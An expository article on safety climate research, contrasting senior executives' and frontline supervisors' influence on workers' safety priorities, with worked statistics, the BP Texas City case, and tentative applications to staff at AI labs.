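# Senior executives and frontline supervisors: who sets the safety priorities that staff act on

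## Safety climate in the company and in the work group

Safety climate is workers' shared view of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with other goals, such as speed, output or cost. Organizational psychologists have measured it with questionnaires since 1980, mostly in factories, transport and hospitals. Many questionnaires now have separate questions about senior executives and the worker's own supervisor. The two can have different priorities, and workers then have to decide whose to act on. The same question arises in AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI models. Their staff may take their safety priorities to different degrees from the chief executive and from the team lead or research manager who sets their tasks. Most of the evidence comes from older industries, so any answer for AI labs rests partly on inference.

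A supervisor's instructions can conflict with a company's written safety rules, as they did at BP's refinery in Texas City before an explosion on March 23, 2005, that killed 15 people and injured 180. The explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. BP's policies at the site described startup as especially hazardous, and the startup procedure required a check of every alarm and instrument before the unit ran. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), technicians were partway through testing the critical alarms the day before the explosion when a supervisor called off the remaining tests, on the grounds that startup had begun and there was not enough time. Most of the alarms went untested, but the supervisor initialed the procedure to show that the checks were complete. Early the next morning, one of two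 high-level alarms failed to sound as liquid rose in a tower that operators went on to overfill.

Responsibility for the disaster extended beyond that one supervisor. BP also required a formal pre-startup safety review, which higher managers at the refinery had to sign. Nobody carried it out, and the process safety coordinator for the area did not know that it applied. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the explosion to deficiencies at all levels of the corporation. Still, the episode with the alarms illustrates safety climate well. The technicians had two indications of how much the checks mattered, a written procedure and an instruction from a supervisor on the spot, and they followed the instruction.

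### What the term covers

According to *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016), safety climate is widely defined as workers' "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2017) emphasizes priority, meaning how important workers perceive safety to be at their workplace. Priority is the more useful word because almost everyone in a factory will agree that safety matters, so it is more informative to ask what gets set aside when the crew falls behind.

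In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (2005), Zohar and Luria argue that workers infer which priorities count from many occasions rather than from a single rule or remark. If supervisors repeatedly ignore safety problems, or deal with them only when production allows, workers conclude that speed earns rewards. They can infer a priority only if the pattern is stable and unambiguous. By this standard, a single instruction at Texas City is not a climate, but it would become part of one if the technicians heard much the same thing at every startup.

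Psychologists use the term "safety climate" only when the members of a group or company share an impression of their workplace. They call one person's impression "psychological climate". Safety climate describes the workplace, so it differs from an attitude such as fatalism about accidents, and from a belief that the job is dangerous. A roofer's job can be very hazardous, for example, even if the supervisor never lets anyone skip a harness.

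Researchers have not always kept to these limits. Beus and colleagues gathered 1,504 questions from 62 safety climate questionnaires published over three decades, and three of the researchers judged each question against the definition. They discarded 570 questions, more than a third, as measuring something else. One of these was "My job is hazardous." So when an older study reports that "safety climate" predicts accidents, it is worth checking its questions before relying on the result.

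Safety climate and safety culture are related ideas, and people often use the two names interchangeably. Griffin and Curcuruto use the terms more strictly. For them, culture means the underlying assumptions and values that guide behavior in an organization, many of which its members could not easily put into words. Climate is the part nearer the surface, which workers can report in a survey at a given moment. But many studies with "safety culture" in their titles used climate surveys, so the survey questions are a better guide than the title to which of the two a study measured. Bergman and Payne (2018), in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, note that what specialists in environment, health and safety call culture corresponds to what organizational scientists call climate.

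Managers have espoused priorities, which they declare in policies and speeches, and enacted priorities, which show in what they pay for, enforce and reward. Safety climate is how workers perceive the enacted priorities, so a company with an excellent written safety policy can still have a poor safety climate.

A questionnaire separates declarations from actions less clearly. Zohar and Luria asked workers about both declarations, such as whether top management regularly holds safety-awareness events, and actions, such as whether it quickly corrects a hazard even when the correction is costly. Workers who gave high ratings on one kind of question strongly tended to do so on the other, and the researchers combined all the answers into a single score. Energetic talk about safety can presumably raise that score a little, even where enforcement is weak.

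### From one level to two

Dov Zohar of the Technion introduced the measure in 1980 with a 40-item questionnaire for workers in 20 Israeli industrial organizations. He treated safety climate as a property of the whole company and measured it by averaging the workers' answers. Some items concerned matters the company controls, such as the effect of safe conduct on promotion. Others had more to do with co-workers, such as the effect of safe conduct on a worker's social standing.

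Twenty years later, Zohar (2000) surveyed 53 work groups in a single manufacturing company for *A group-level model of safety climate*. This time the questions covered supervisors' practices rather than company policy. Members of the same group tended to agree, but the groups differed. Because all 53 groups worked under the same top managers and official policies, these differences are hard to explain if climate exists only at the company level. Zohar and Luria then combined the company and work-group levels in one model and tested it in 36 manufacturing plants.

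In their model, top managers set policies, which are strategic goals and the means of reaching them, and procedures, which are more detailed guidelines for action under those policies. Supervisors turn the procedures into practices, which are directions for a particular crew facing a particular job. At Texas City, the recognition that startups are dangerous belonged to policy, the required alarm check was a procedure, and telling the technicians to stop was a practice. Supervisory discretion, the room a supervisor has to decide how to apply a company policy, allows two groups in one company to end up with different climates.

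Organization-level safety climate is workers' shared view of top management's priorities, which they judge from the policies and procedures that management actually enforces. Group-level climate is a work group's shared view of its supervisor's priorities, which the members judge from daily practice. A worker normally holds both views at once and can think well of top management and badly of the supervisor, or the reverse.

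For that reason a survey question has to name its subject. Take a loosely worded statement such as "Management here takes safety seriously". One worker will picture the chief executive and another the shift supervisor, and nobody can tell from the average which of the two it describes. Zohar and Luria avoid this by starting every item with the person or people it concerns. Two of their items cover almost the same situation at different levels:

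| | Organization-level climate | Group-level climate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the item | "Top management in this plant–company" | "My direct supervisor" |
| Rest of the item | "Is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule" | "Refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule" |
| Whose answers researchers average | Everyone in the company | Members of one work group |

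Both items describe late work, so a worker who agrees with one and rejects the other is probably telling the managers apart. The wording does not match perfectly, since refusing to ignore rules is slightly different from being strict, and only data can show whether workers reliably distinguish between the managers.

The item should not be about the respondent, either. Beus and colleagues dropped statements like "I regularly contribute to our safety efforts", since a conscientious worker can truthfully agree with that even in a group that neglects safety. To get respondents thinking about their group, the online survey first asked how many people reported to the same supervisor as they did, before asking about safety.

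### Who counts as top management

"Top management" here means senior executives, who are the chief executive and that person's direct reports. A frontline supervisor is the manager who directs a work group's daily tasks. Middle managers are everyone in between, and a large company may have several ranks of them. At Texas City, each crew had a frontline supervisor who reported to a unit superintendent. Other managers above the superintendents ran the refinery, and they too ranked below BP's senior executives.

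Zohar and Luria surveyed small and medium-sized plants, where the people running the plant may also run the company. If they had put the same survey item to a technician at Texas City, the technician would probably have taken "top management in this plant" to mean the refinery's managers, who were middle managers of BP by the definitions above. A finding about top management in a plant of a few hundred people therefore may not apply to a chief executive whom most of the staff have never met.

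In an AI lab the frontline supervisor is usually a team lead or research manager. The match is based on function, because safety climate researchers developed their definitions largely on shop floors and job titles can mislead. A manager who directs the daily work of five researchers is a frontline supervisor, while a head of research who reports to the chief executive is a senior executive. If one person sets a researcher's daily tasks and another writes the annual review, the one who sets the tasks is the supervisor here. The reviewer may also have considerable influence, which a survey about "my direct supervisor" could easily miss or confuse with the supervisor's.

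### Level, strength and variability

Climate level is how high a priority staff think safety has, usually measured by the average survey score. Climate strength is how closely the members of a unit agree. Zohar and Luria measure it by the standard deviation of the answers within the unit, with the sign reversed so that a higher number means closer agreement. Level and strength are separate properties, so a crew whose members all agree that speed comes first has a low but strong climate.

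Climate variability is how much group-level climate differs between the work groups of one organization. Zohar and Luria calculate it as the standard deviation of the group averages.

An invented example shows why the company average is not enough. Two companies, Alder and Birch, each have three teams of four people. Everyone rates how strongly they agree that their direct supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

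| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5, 5, 4, 4 (average 4.5) | 3, 3, 3, 3 (average 3) | 2, 2, 1, 1 (average 1.5) | 3 |
| Birch | 1, 3, 3, 5 (average 3) | 1, 3, 3, 5 (average 3) | 2, 2, 4, 4 (average 3) | 3 |

Alder and Birch have the same twelve answers, distributed differently among their teams, so a chief executive who saw only the company averages could not tell the companies apart. In Alder, teammates nearly agree but the teams differ widely, and the standard deviation of the team averages is 1.5. In Birch, that standard deviation is zero because every team averages 3, but people who work for the same supervisor rate that supervisor very differently.

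Researchers check for this with two kinds of statistic. One is within-group agreement, which is calculated for each team separately. The common index, rwg, is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the team's answers (the square of the standard deviation) to the variance expected if people answered at random. With five answer options that random variance is 2, according to help text for the index on Quantargo. Perfect agreement scores 1. Alder's teams score 0.83, 1 and 0.83, all above 0.70, a common threshold for treating a team's average as the view of the team. In Birch the third team scores 0.33, and the other two score below zero because their answers are more scattered than random ones would be. Strictly speaking, the twelve opinions in Birch do not form a group-level climate on this question.

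Zohar and Luria chose the standard deviation to measure climate strength partly because the agreement index rwg can overstate agreement, and partly because there is no obviously right way to define the random answers it uses as a benchmark. People tend to use only part of a scale, so a benchmark that assumes all five answers are equally likely can make agreement look stronger than it is.

ICC(1), an intraclass correlation coefficient, is calculated across all the teams. It is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between units rather than within them. Bliese's software documentation page, *Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficient 1 or ICC(1) from an aov model*, describes it as the amount of individual-level variance that group membership can "explain". In Alder, the squared distances of the twelve answers from the company average add up to 20. Differences between the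 team averages account for 18 of that, and differences between teammates account for the other 2.

The formula adjusts those totals for the number of teams and people. The between-team figure becomes 18 ÷ 2 = 9, and the within-team figure becomes 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22. For teams of four, ICC(1) is then (9 − 0.22) ÷ (9 + 3 × 0.22), or about 0.91, so knowing which team someone belongs to is nearly enough to predict their answer. In Birch, knowing someone's team doesn't help at all, and the formula gives a negative number, which in practice means there is no variation between the teams.

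High agreement does not guarantee a high ICC(1). If nearly everyone in a company answers 4, agreement is high within every team, but the teams differ little from each other, so ICC(1) can be low. Real surveys often show a similar pattern. Across 186 work groups in a Chilean mining company and two American petrochemical workplaces, Beus and colleagues found a median agreement of at least 0.97 on their 30-item questionnaire, but an ICC(1) of 0.22. About a fifth of the variation in answers was between work groups, and the rest was between people in the same group.

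The two patterns would call for different responses. At Alder, an executive has reason to look at the third team, though not yet to blame its supervisor, who may have the tightest deadlines or the most awkward equipment. Much of the effort in a company-wide campaign would go to people who already think their supervisor is firm about safety. At Birch, there is no weak team, so somebody would have to ask why four people with the same supervisor see such different things. The supervisor's own inconsistency is a likely place to start, since Zohar and Luria hold that agreement grows out of clear and stable practices.

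## How supervisors turn company policy into daily priorities

A supervisor shapes a crew's safety climate through many small decisions about how company policy applies to the job at hand. For example, a packaging plant might introduce a policy that requires crews to stop any machine with a faulty guard, the cover that keeps hands away from moving parts. Weeks later, the sensor on one guard keeps tripping although the guard looks sound, and no electrician is free until the afternoon. The policy's writer did not foresee this situation, so the supervisor can stop the machine and lose half a day's output, run it slowly with somebody watching, or tape over the sensor and carry on.

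The crew learns little from that one decision, but after half a dozen like it, they have a good idea of what the supervisor does when a precaution gets in the way of the day's target, and which workers get thanked afterward. In Zohar and Luria's 2005 theory, workers use this pattern to predict what will probably happen if they work safely or if they work fast, and they behave accordingly. Because the cues often conflict, Zohar and Luria expect crew members to talk to each other and agree on an interpretation.

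A supervisor's decisions are better evidence of priorities when safety conflicts with another goal. Insisting on safety goggles while a truck waits at the loading dock means accepting a delay for the sake of safety. On a quiet morning, the same insistence may reflect concern for safety or just a liking for rules. Several of the survey questions about supervisors concern such conflicts. One that Zohar (2016) listed in a symposium presentation is whether the supervisor is strict about working safely at the end of a shift, "when we want to go home".

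### Where the discretion comes from

Zohar and Luria give four reasons why supervisors would still have discretion even if a company wrote better rules. The first is that procedures have gaps, because people, machines and surroundings combine in more ways than any rulebook can cover, as with the tripping sensor. Some jobs have more of these gaps than others. Maintenance workers run into more varied problems than production-line workers do, so their supervisors presumably have to improvise more often.

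Supervisors also have to set priorities because company goals conflict, and extra procedures do not remove the conflict. Suppose the schedule calls for 40 pallets by four o'clock, and the lifting procedure requires two people for each load. When the crew is one person short, the supervisor cannot satisfy both. The executives have asked for speed and for care without saying how much of one they would give up for the other. Zohar and Luria trace this to a basic conflict between the quantity and quality of work, which they also see outside safety, such as between quick transactions and good customer service.

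Supervisors also have discretion in their personal relations with crew members, which formal procedures only partly govern. A supervisor might let a trusted veteran skip a check but make a newcomer go through every step. That may be a sensible judgment about the two people, but it gives them different evidence about how much the check matters, which should weaken agreement within the crew.

Supervisors also set priorities according to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about why accidents happen. *Safety Culture and Management* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, retells an example by Petersen, a writer on safety management. Two companies with similar accident investigation policies had similar incidents. At one, the supervisor decided that the workers had behaved unsafely, warned them and updated their safety records. At the other, the supervisor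 noticed that the operator had been under severe pressure to meet deadlines after breakdowns slowed production, and that recent cutbacks had left workers worried about their jobs.

Workers at the first company probably became warier of reporting the next incident. But the two supervisors don't deserve all the credit or blame. Senior managers at the first company commended the supervisor for enforcing safety, while those at the second acknowledged the maintenance problem and called a meeting of all employees. In the article, the example illustrates how much senior management influences what supervisors consider the right response. The company may therefore shape much of what a supervisor believes.

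Supervisors' discretion also has limits. Executives expect them to carry out policies rather than rewrite them, and some policies leave less room than others. At a company that takes machine guards seriously, a supervisor who tapes over a sensor every day will eventually have to explain it. Zohar and Luria therefore predicted that work groups in the same company would differ less from each other than groups from different companies.

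### Evidence that the pattern of decisions matters

Zohar and Luria tested part of the theory in army field units in 2004 by examining how leaders resolved conflicts between safety and the mission. Units had a higher safety climate level if their leaders favored safety more often. They had a stronger climate, meaning closer agreement among the soldiers, if their leaders were consistent from one situation to another.

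A hypothetical example shows why the share and the consistency can have separate effects. Two platoon leaders each face ten conflicts during vehicle maintenance and ten on field exercises.

| | Maintenance: decisions favoring safety | Exercises: decisions favoring safety | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Leader B | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |

The two platoons should have about the same climate level. But B never compromises on safety with mechanics and usually does with drivers, so a mechanic and a driver would honestly describe B differently. A's soldiers have much the same experience wherever they work, so they should agree more closely.

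An important limitation of the army study is that the researchers used leaders' scripts, their habitual ways of handling a type of situation, as a stand-in for what the leaders did. The results therefore describe how leaders tend to act more than how they were seen to act. An effect is also easier to find in army units, because soldiers are less free than most employees to argue with a superior or quit. Still, the researchers compared the scripts with injuries as well as opinions, and safety climate accounted for part of the relationship between the scripts and the injury rate over the following six months.

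Zohar had already linked group-level climate to injuries in his 2000 study of 53 work groups. He counted microaccidents, his term for minor injuries that result from how people work and require medical attention. Serious accidents are usually too rare to compare across a few dozen small groups, but cuts and bruises happen often enough. Zohar measured climate first and then recorded microaccidents for five months. Workers' perceptions of their supervisors' safety practices predicted these injuries even after he controlled for group and individual risk factors.

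Because the groups belonged to one company, differences in official policy cannot explain the result. Climate was measured before the injuries, so workers could not have based their answers on those injuries, but they could have based them on earlier accidents. A crew with worn-out equipment might have been getting hurt for years, rated its supervisor poorly for that reason, and then kept getting hurt. Statistical controls for risk reduce this problem but do not remove it. Experiments that change supervisors' behavior are a better test of cause and effect.

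### Daily praise and yearly reviews

Companies reward and punish people through annual performance reviews, pay raises and job transfers. Supervisors mostly use smaller rewards and punishments, such as praise or criticism, a better job assignment or shift, and occasionally a formal commendation or complaint. Zohar and Luria still expect supervisors' responses to have more influence on how people work, because they are frequent and immediate. A worker who finishes early by skipping a step may hear "nice work" within minutes. Any effect on the annual review is months away and hard to predict.

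Zohar and Luria base this on two tendencies from research on decision-making. In melioration bias, short-term outcomes affect people's expectations more than outcomes weeks or months away. In recency bias, people give the latest outcomes more weight than the overall record justifies. Both can lead people to choices that leave them worse off in the long run. For example, a worker who would do better over the year by working carefully, and even knows it, might keep rushing because rushing earns approval today.

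Accidents do little to correct this, since most shortcuts don't cause one. In the Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, Dov Zohar warned companies against making "zero injuries" their safety goal, because a company can go many years without an incident and still have poor safety practices. Likewise, if a worker's shortcut causes harm once in a thousand times, the supervisor's reaction is the only consequence the worker will see most of the other 999 times.

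A very large distant reward, such as a promotion, is harder for the theory to deal with. Suppose an engineer faces 200 conflicts between safety and speed in a year, and each shortcut earns approval from the supervisor that the engineer values at 1 point. A promotion is worth 1,000 points. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see what has to be true for the promotion to win:

- If working safely all year raises the chance of promotion by 10 percentage points, it is worth 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 points. Spread over 200 decisions, that is half a point each, and the supervisor's approval is worth more.
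- If it raises the chance by 40 percentage points, it is worth 400 points, or 2 points per decision. The promotion now wins, unless the engineer discounts distant rewards by more than half.

The reward's influence therefore depends largely on how much safe conduct affects the engineer's chance of getting it, and on whether the engineer believes that it does, rather than on its size alone. The calculation also assumes that each decision makes a small, equal difference. A company that dismisses people for a single serious breach puts the whole reward at risk in every decision, although the engineer will allow for the chance of never being caught. An executive could use such a policy to compete with the influence of a supervisor's daily approval, but it would frighten some staff and lead to hidden mistakes.

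There is another reason to be cautious about applying the theory to careers. One of the experiments Zohar and Luria rely on, by Barron and Erev, studied what its title calls "small feedback-based decisions", in which people learn from the outcomes of their choices. People get few chances to learn about promotion that way. They hear about the criteria and watch who gets ahead, and they may think about it for months. A bias in small, repeated choices may not be as strong in such a decision.

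Who controls promotion also matters. Zohar and Luria cite analyses by Stajkovic and Luthans in which personal attention and recognition from superiors reinforced behavior at least as strongly as the later personnel outcomes they signal. If the supervisor's recommendation largely decides who is promoted, praise is an early sign of promotion, and the prospect of that large reward adds to the supervisor's influence. Senior executives can compete with that influence only if they judge people partly on their own evidence.

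Equity, a share in the ownership of the company, works differently because its value depends on how the whole company does, which one employee's decision to run or skip a test will rarely change. Equity may make staff more sympathetic to a rushed launch, or more worried about a disaster that could ruin the company, but it does not reward a particular careful act. This matters at AI labs, where staff may have a lot of money in equity. Zohar and Luria tested the theory on production workers, so applying it to AI labs is an inference.

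### Supervisors and the rest of the shop floor

According to Zohar and Luria, two field studies by Marcel Simard and Alain Marchand both indicate that supervisors' safety practices are the main predictor of safety behavior, and that top management's commitment adds only a little. *A multilevel analysis of organisational factors* (1995) examined whether work groups took safety initiatives. *Workgroups propensity to comply with safety rules* (1997) examined whether they obeyed safety rules, using data on 1,061 work groups from a random sample of 97 manufacturing plants.

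In 1997, Simard and Marchand compared how conditions close to the work and conditions across the firm affect compliance with safety rules. Conditions close to the work included hazards, cohesion and cooperation in the group, and the supervisor's experience and approach to safety. Firm-wide conditions included top management's commitment to safety and the firm's social and economic characteristics. Conditions close to the work were the main influence on compliance, as the theory predicts. But the best predictors among them were social relationships on the shop floor, which involve co-workers as well as the supervisor. A tight-knit crew may therefore follow the rules even under a mediocre supervisor.

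Simard and Marchand also concluded that management could substantially influence those relationships. Senior managers could commit to developing the safety program and to setting up ways for management and workers to regulate safety jointly, and managers could encourage supervisors to involve workers in safety. If top management affects safety partly by improving relationships on the shop floor, a comparison that holds those relationships constant will understate its influence, so a small additional effect of executives does not mean that they matter little.

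A more recent comparison, among firefighters, had mixed results. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* covers two waves of surveys in U.S. fire departments, with 17,627 people from 275 departments in the first. In that wave, each additional point on the average score for supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5% lower odds of reporting an injury in the previous 12 months, compared with 2% for management's commitment. In the second wave, management's commitment stood out instead, with 10% lower odds per point in volunteer departments.

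The gap between 5% and 2% is hard to interpret because a point may not represent the same amount of improvement on both scales. The injuries also happened before the survey, so they may have affected how injured firefighters rated their supervisors and managers. Together with the 1997 study, these results give reason to expect that supervisors matter a good deal, but they do not establish that supervisors generally matter more than anyone else.

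### Amplifying executive priorities

According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, an earlier study by Simard and Marchand of more than a thousand frontline supervisors found that their approaches to safety only imperfectly matched those of top management. A strong majority of the supervisors were involved in safety, some by relying on control and others by encouraging workers to take part in preventing accidents. In a small minority of organizations, supervisors left safety to the workers.

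A supervisor amplifies safety by giving it more weight than the executives do. At the packaging plant, this could mean stopping the machine for the faulty sensor when the plant's managers would have accepted running it slowly. In *Group Leaders as Gatekeepers*, Zohar and Luria (2010) studied this in risky operations, focusing on transformational leaders, who inspire people with a shared purpose and take an interest in them as individuals. When the organization's safety climate was poor, groups under these leaders had a better one. When workers across the organization disagreed about how high a priority safety was, these groups agreed more closely.

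Zohar and Luria describe such supervisors as gatekeepers who can protect their groups from harmful priorities higher up. Workers who admire a supervisor may rate that person's commitment to safety generously, which could explain part of the pattern. But there are other signs of amplification. In the 36 plants that Zohar and Luria studied in 2005, most of the groups whose safety climate differed markedly from the company's had a stronger one.

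Supervisors can amplify safety policy more effectively for some hazards than for others. They can slow a job down, insist on protective equipment or spend an extra ten minutes explaining a risk. Hazards such as noise and toxic substances are harder for them to control because control depends largely on top management's procedures and decisions. A work group can therefore have a good safety climate and still be exposed to dangerous ventilation. By inference from factories, a team lead in an AI lab could insist on careful testing but might be unable to provide the computing power for it.

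### Filtering them

Supervisors filter executives' priorities when they pass on only some of them to their teams. Suppose the chief executive of an AI lab asks staff to test models for dangerous abilities, report odd results and delay a launch if the tests are incomplete. At the weekly meeting, a team lead mentions only the tests before moving on to the schedule. The team lead has said nothing false, but a researcher who gets an odd result won't know that the chief executive wanted to hear about it.

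In the gatekeeper study, supervisors' views of the organization's priorities were more closely related to their group members' views when the supervisors were transformational. Zohar and Luria conclude that these supervisors kept their members better informed of the priorities as the supervisors perceived them. If a supervisor wrongly thinks that executives care only about output, communicating well will spread the mistake. This also means that workers' answers about top management partly reflect what they have heard from their supervisor, which makes the two levels harder to separate in a survey.

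Supervisors can filter safety policy without being careless or hostile. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, Petersen thought most lower-level managers were cynical about safety because upper management sent mixed messages and launched short-lived programs with little lasting effect. A supervisor who has watched three safety campaigns fade may well give the fourth only two minutes at the end of a meeting. Executives might then blame the supervisor for a poor response that they themselves helped to cause.

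Filtering can also protect a group. If executives are impatient about a deadline, a supervisor may tell the crew when the work is due without passing on the impatience. Safety then remains a higher priority for the crew than it would if the supervisor repeated everything from the managers' meeting. The result is similar to amplification, although the supervisor has not asked for extra precautions.

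### Contradicting them

A supervisor contradicts executives by rewarding the opposite of what they ask for. Zohar and Luria give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. Even if the supervisor enforces those procedures the rest of the time, workers will learn that they can skip them when they are in a hurry.

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Policy, Leadership and Culture* (2011) describes it as common for management to write a safety policy and then fail to ensure that managers and supervisors enforce it every day. A supervisor who breaks such a policy may still be doing what senior managers want. At Texas City, the supervisor who called off the alarm checks went against BP's written startup procedure. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's finding of deficiencies at all levels of the corporation is a reason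 not to assume that this also went against what the managers above would have rewarded.

When a supervisor puts the schedule ahead of a safety policy, the executives' response once they find out is one sign of whether the supervisor went against their priorities. If they reprimand the supervisor and accept the delay next time, the supervisor had contradicted a real priority, but if they pay a bonus for finishing on schedule, the supervisor had understood them well enough.

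A survey could help show whether a supervisor is contradicting executives or passing on their priorities. Workers whose supervisor contradicts safety-minded executives should rate top management highly on safety and the supervisor poorly. Workers whose supervisor passes on executives' preference for speed should rate both poorly, if they can see what the executives reward. However, a supervisor who cuts corners may tell the crew that the order came from above, and the crew might then give top management a low score for a decision no executive made or knew about.

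## Testing whether company climate works through the work group

To test whether executives affect safety through supervisors, researchers need data from many companies, each with several work groups. They also need separate ratings of top management and supervisors, and a safety measure that does not come from the workers who gave those ratings. Zohar and Luria's 2005 study met all these conditions, but several later tests did not.

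Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants in the metal, food, plastics and chemical industries. On average, a plant had 11 groups and a group had 10 workers. Workers answered anonymously during working hours, and 88% took part. The researchers scored 16 questions about top management and 16 about the direct supervisor.

Over the next three months, observers checked each group seven times at random moments. They looked at nine kinds of behavior, such as how people handled machines, kept the floor clear and used protective equipment, and calculated the percentage that was safe. The average was 66%. Meanwhile, a senior safety inspector audited each plant on 14 engineering matters, including noise, fire and toxic hazards, and gave it a score from 1 to 10. The inspector also rated workers' behavior, and these ratings agreed well with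 the observers' averages for each plant, with a correlation of 0.84. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.)

### The three steps

Mediation means that a cause has its effect through something in between. If organization-level climate affects behavior only through group-level climate, it should predict behavior on its own, and it should also predict group-level climate. It should no longer predict behavior once the analysis includes group-level climate. Zohar and Luria tested these three expectations in turn, controlling each time for how hazardous the plant's technology and materials were.

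| Step | Relationship tested | F | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organization-level climate and safe behavior | 12.7 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Organization-level climate and group-level climate | 41.1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Both climates and safe behavior | Organization-level 2.56, group-level 44.3 | 0.19 |

R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. The F value measures how clearly a relationship stands out from chance. With this many groups, it has to reach about 3.9 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. In the third step, organization-level climate was no longer a statistically significant predictor of behavior, as its F value fell from 12.7 to 2.56. Zohar and Luria call this complete mediation, also known as full mediation.

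The published correlations allow a rough estimate of how much of the relationship between organization-level climate and safe behavior depends on the work group's own climate. Organization-level climate correlates at 0.41 with group-level climate and at 0.20 with safe behavior, and group-level climate correlates at 0.38 with safe behavior.

- With organization-level climate held constant, the path from group-level climate to behavior is (0.38 − 0.20 × 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41²), or about 0.36.
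- The path from organization-level climate through the group to behavior is 0.41 × 0.36, or about 0.15.
- The remainder of the 0.20, about 0.05, does not run through group-level climate.

By this estimate, about three-quarters of the relationship operates through the work group. The calculation treats the 401 groups as unrelated, even though groups in the same plant have the same executives and often similar equipment. Zohar and Luria's models account for this nesting, so their three steps are better evidence than these figures.

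Zohar and Luria did not detect a direct effect of executives on behavior, but the study cannot establish that the remaining 0.05 is really zero. Even if the 401 groups were unrelated, the margin of error would be about 0.10 in either direction, so the data would be consistent with a direct path of either zero or 0.15.

### What full mediation means

Full mediation means that executives influence behavior by changing what happens in the work groups. If executives had no influence, organization-level climate should not have predicted behavior in the first step.

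Under full mediation, the imagined packaging plant's policy on faulty guards will make workers safer only to the extent that supervisors start stopping machines or otherwise show that they take guards more seriously. An executive who wants to know whether the policy is working should therefore look at what supervisors do when a guard fails and an order is late.

The correlations may also understate executives' importance. In a rough conversion using the published standard deviations, an extra point of organization-level climate on the five-point scale was associated with about 7 percentage points more safe behavior, and an extra point of group-level climate with about 6 when organization-level climate was held constant. Organization-level climate has the lower correlation with behavior partly because plants differed less from each other (standard deviation 0.36 points) than groups did (0.72).

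A one-point improvement across a whole plant would therefore be exceptional. But if the relationships are causal, it would affect about 11 groups, while the same improvement in one supervisor would affect about 10 people.

### Safe behavior and safe equipment

Which climate predicts safety better depends on what the researchers count as safety. The pattern reverses between the two outcomes in Zohar and Luria's study:

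| | Correlation with observed safe behavior | Correlation with engineering audit |
|---|---|---|
| Organization-level climate | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Group-level climate | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The reversal makes sense because a supervisor can get people to wear ear protection but usually can't replace a noisy press. Zohar and Luria chose the outcomes with this in mind and used the audit to check that their organization-level questions measured something real. They tested mediation only for behavior. Repeating the path arithmetic for the audit shows that about 0.45 of the 0.46 does not run through group-level climate. A researcher who had only the audits could have concluded that executives affect safety almost entirely without supervisors.

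Some of the reversal comes from how the study measured each outcome. Every group in a plant has the same organization-level score, so that score cannot explain why one group works more safely than another in the same plant, while group-level climate can. The audit favors the organization-level score, because each plant has only one audit score and differences between its groups cannot explain it. Comparing 0.38 with 0.20 for behavior is therefore not a fair comparison of supervisors and executives.

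By inference, the answer for an AI lab would also depend on the outcome. The team lead might have more influence on whether researchers write up an alarming test result, while executives might have more influence on how well the company protects its models from theft.

### Formal procedures

Formalization is how far detailed written procedures govern work. Zohar and Luria measured it by asking workers about their own jobs, using statements such as "There is only one way to do my work". They expected company climate and group climate to match more closely in highly formalized groups, where a supervisor has less room to depart from company policy.

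The results supported this, although the effect was modest. On average, an extra point of organization-level climate went with 0.86 points more group-level climate. Each extra point of formalization increased that figure by 0.27. Including this effect of formalization raised the share of variation explained from 22% to 25%.

Formalized groups also tended to have a higher group-level climate, with a correlation of 0.33. Zohar and Luria suggest that departures from safe practice are easier to notice where procedures are detailed. Another possible explanation is that supervisors who care about safety insist on the written procedure, so their crews describe their work as more formalized.

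Zohar and Luria also looked at climate strength, or how closely workers agree. Where workers across a plant agreed more about top management, members of a group tended to agree more about their supervisor, but the correlation was only 0.20. The researchers conclude that formalization strengthens this link too, but the evidence is doubtful. They mark the result as significant, but its F of 3.80 is just below the required 3.9, and the estimate of 0.28 is smaller than its standard error of 0.31.

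Research is probably less routine than most production work, and written procedures cover less of it. If the finding about climate level carries over to AI labs, which is an inference, the chief executive's priorities would be a poorer guide to any one research team's priorities than to a factory team's.

### Differences between groups in one plant

Climate variability, the standard deviation of the group averages within a plant, was typically 0.60 on the five-point scale. Zohar and Luria predicted that it would be lower in plants where workers agreed more about top management's priorities and in plants where work was more formalized. Both correlations were negative, as predicted, at −0.19 for agreement and −0.24 for formalization, and they report both as significant at the 1% level.

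That description is wrong for a sample of 36 plants. With so few plants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.33 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Zohar and Luria's table applies the same significance thresholds to all its correlations, and those thresholds would suit a sample of a few hundred.

A similar problem affects their conclusion that variability is lowest where agreement and formalization occur together. The combination explained an extra 8% of the variation between plants, which they also mark as significant at the 1% level. From the published figures, its F value should be about 2.9, below the 4.2 or so needed for significance even at the 5% level. Clear priorities and detailed procedures may still make supervisors more alike, but this study provides little evidence that they do.

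Zohar and Luria also discuss the groups whose climate differed from the organization's by at least one standard deviation. Of these groups, 84.2% were above the organization's level. They infer that when supervisors are stricter or laxer about safety than the company, top managers tolerate the stricter ones more readily. They add that this tolerance may last only while the extra safety does not hurt production too much.

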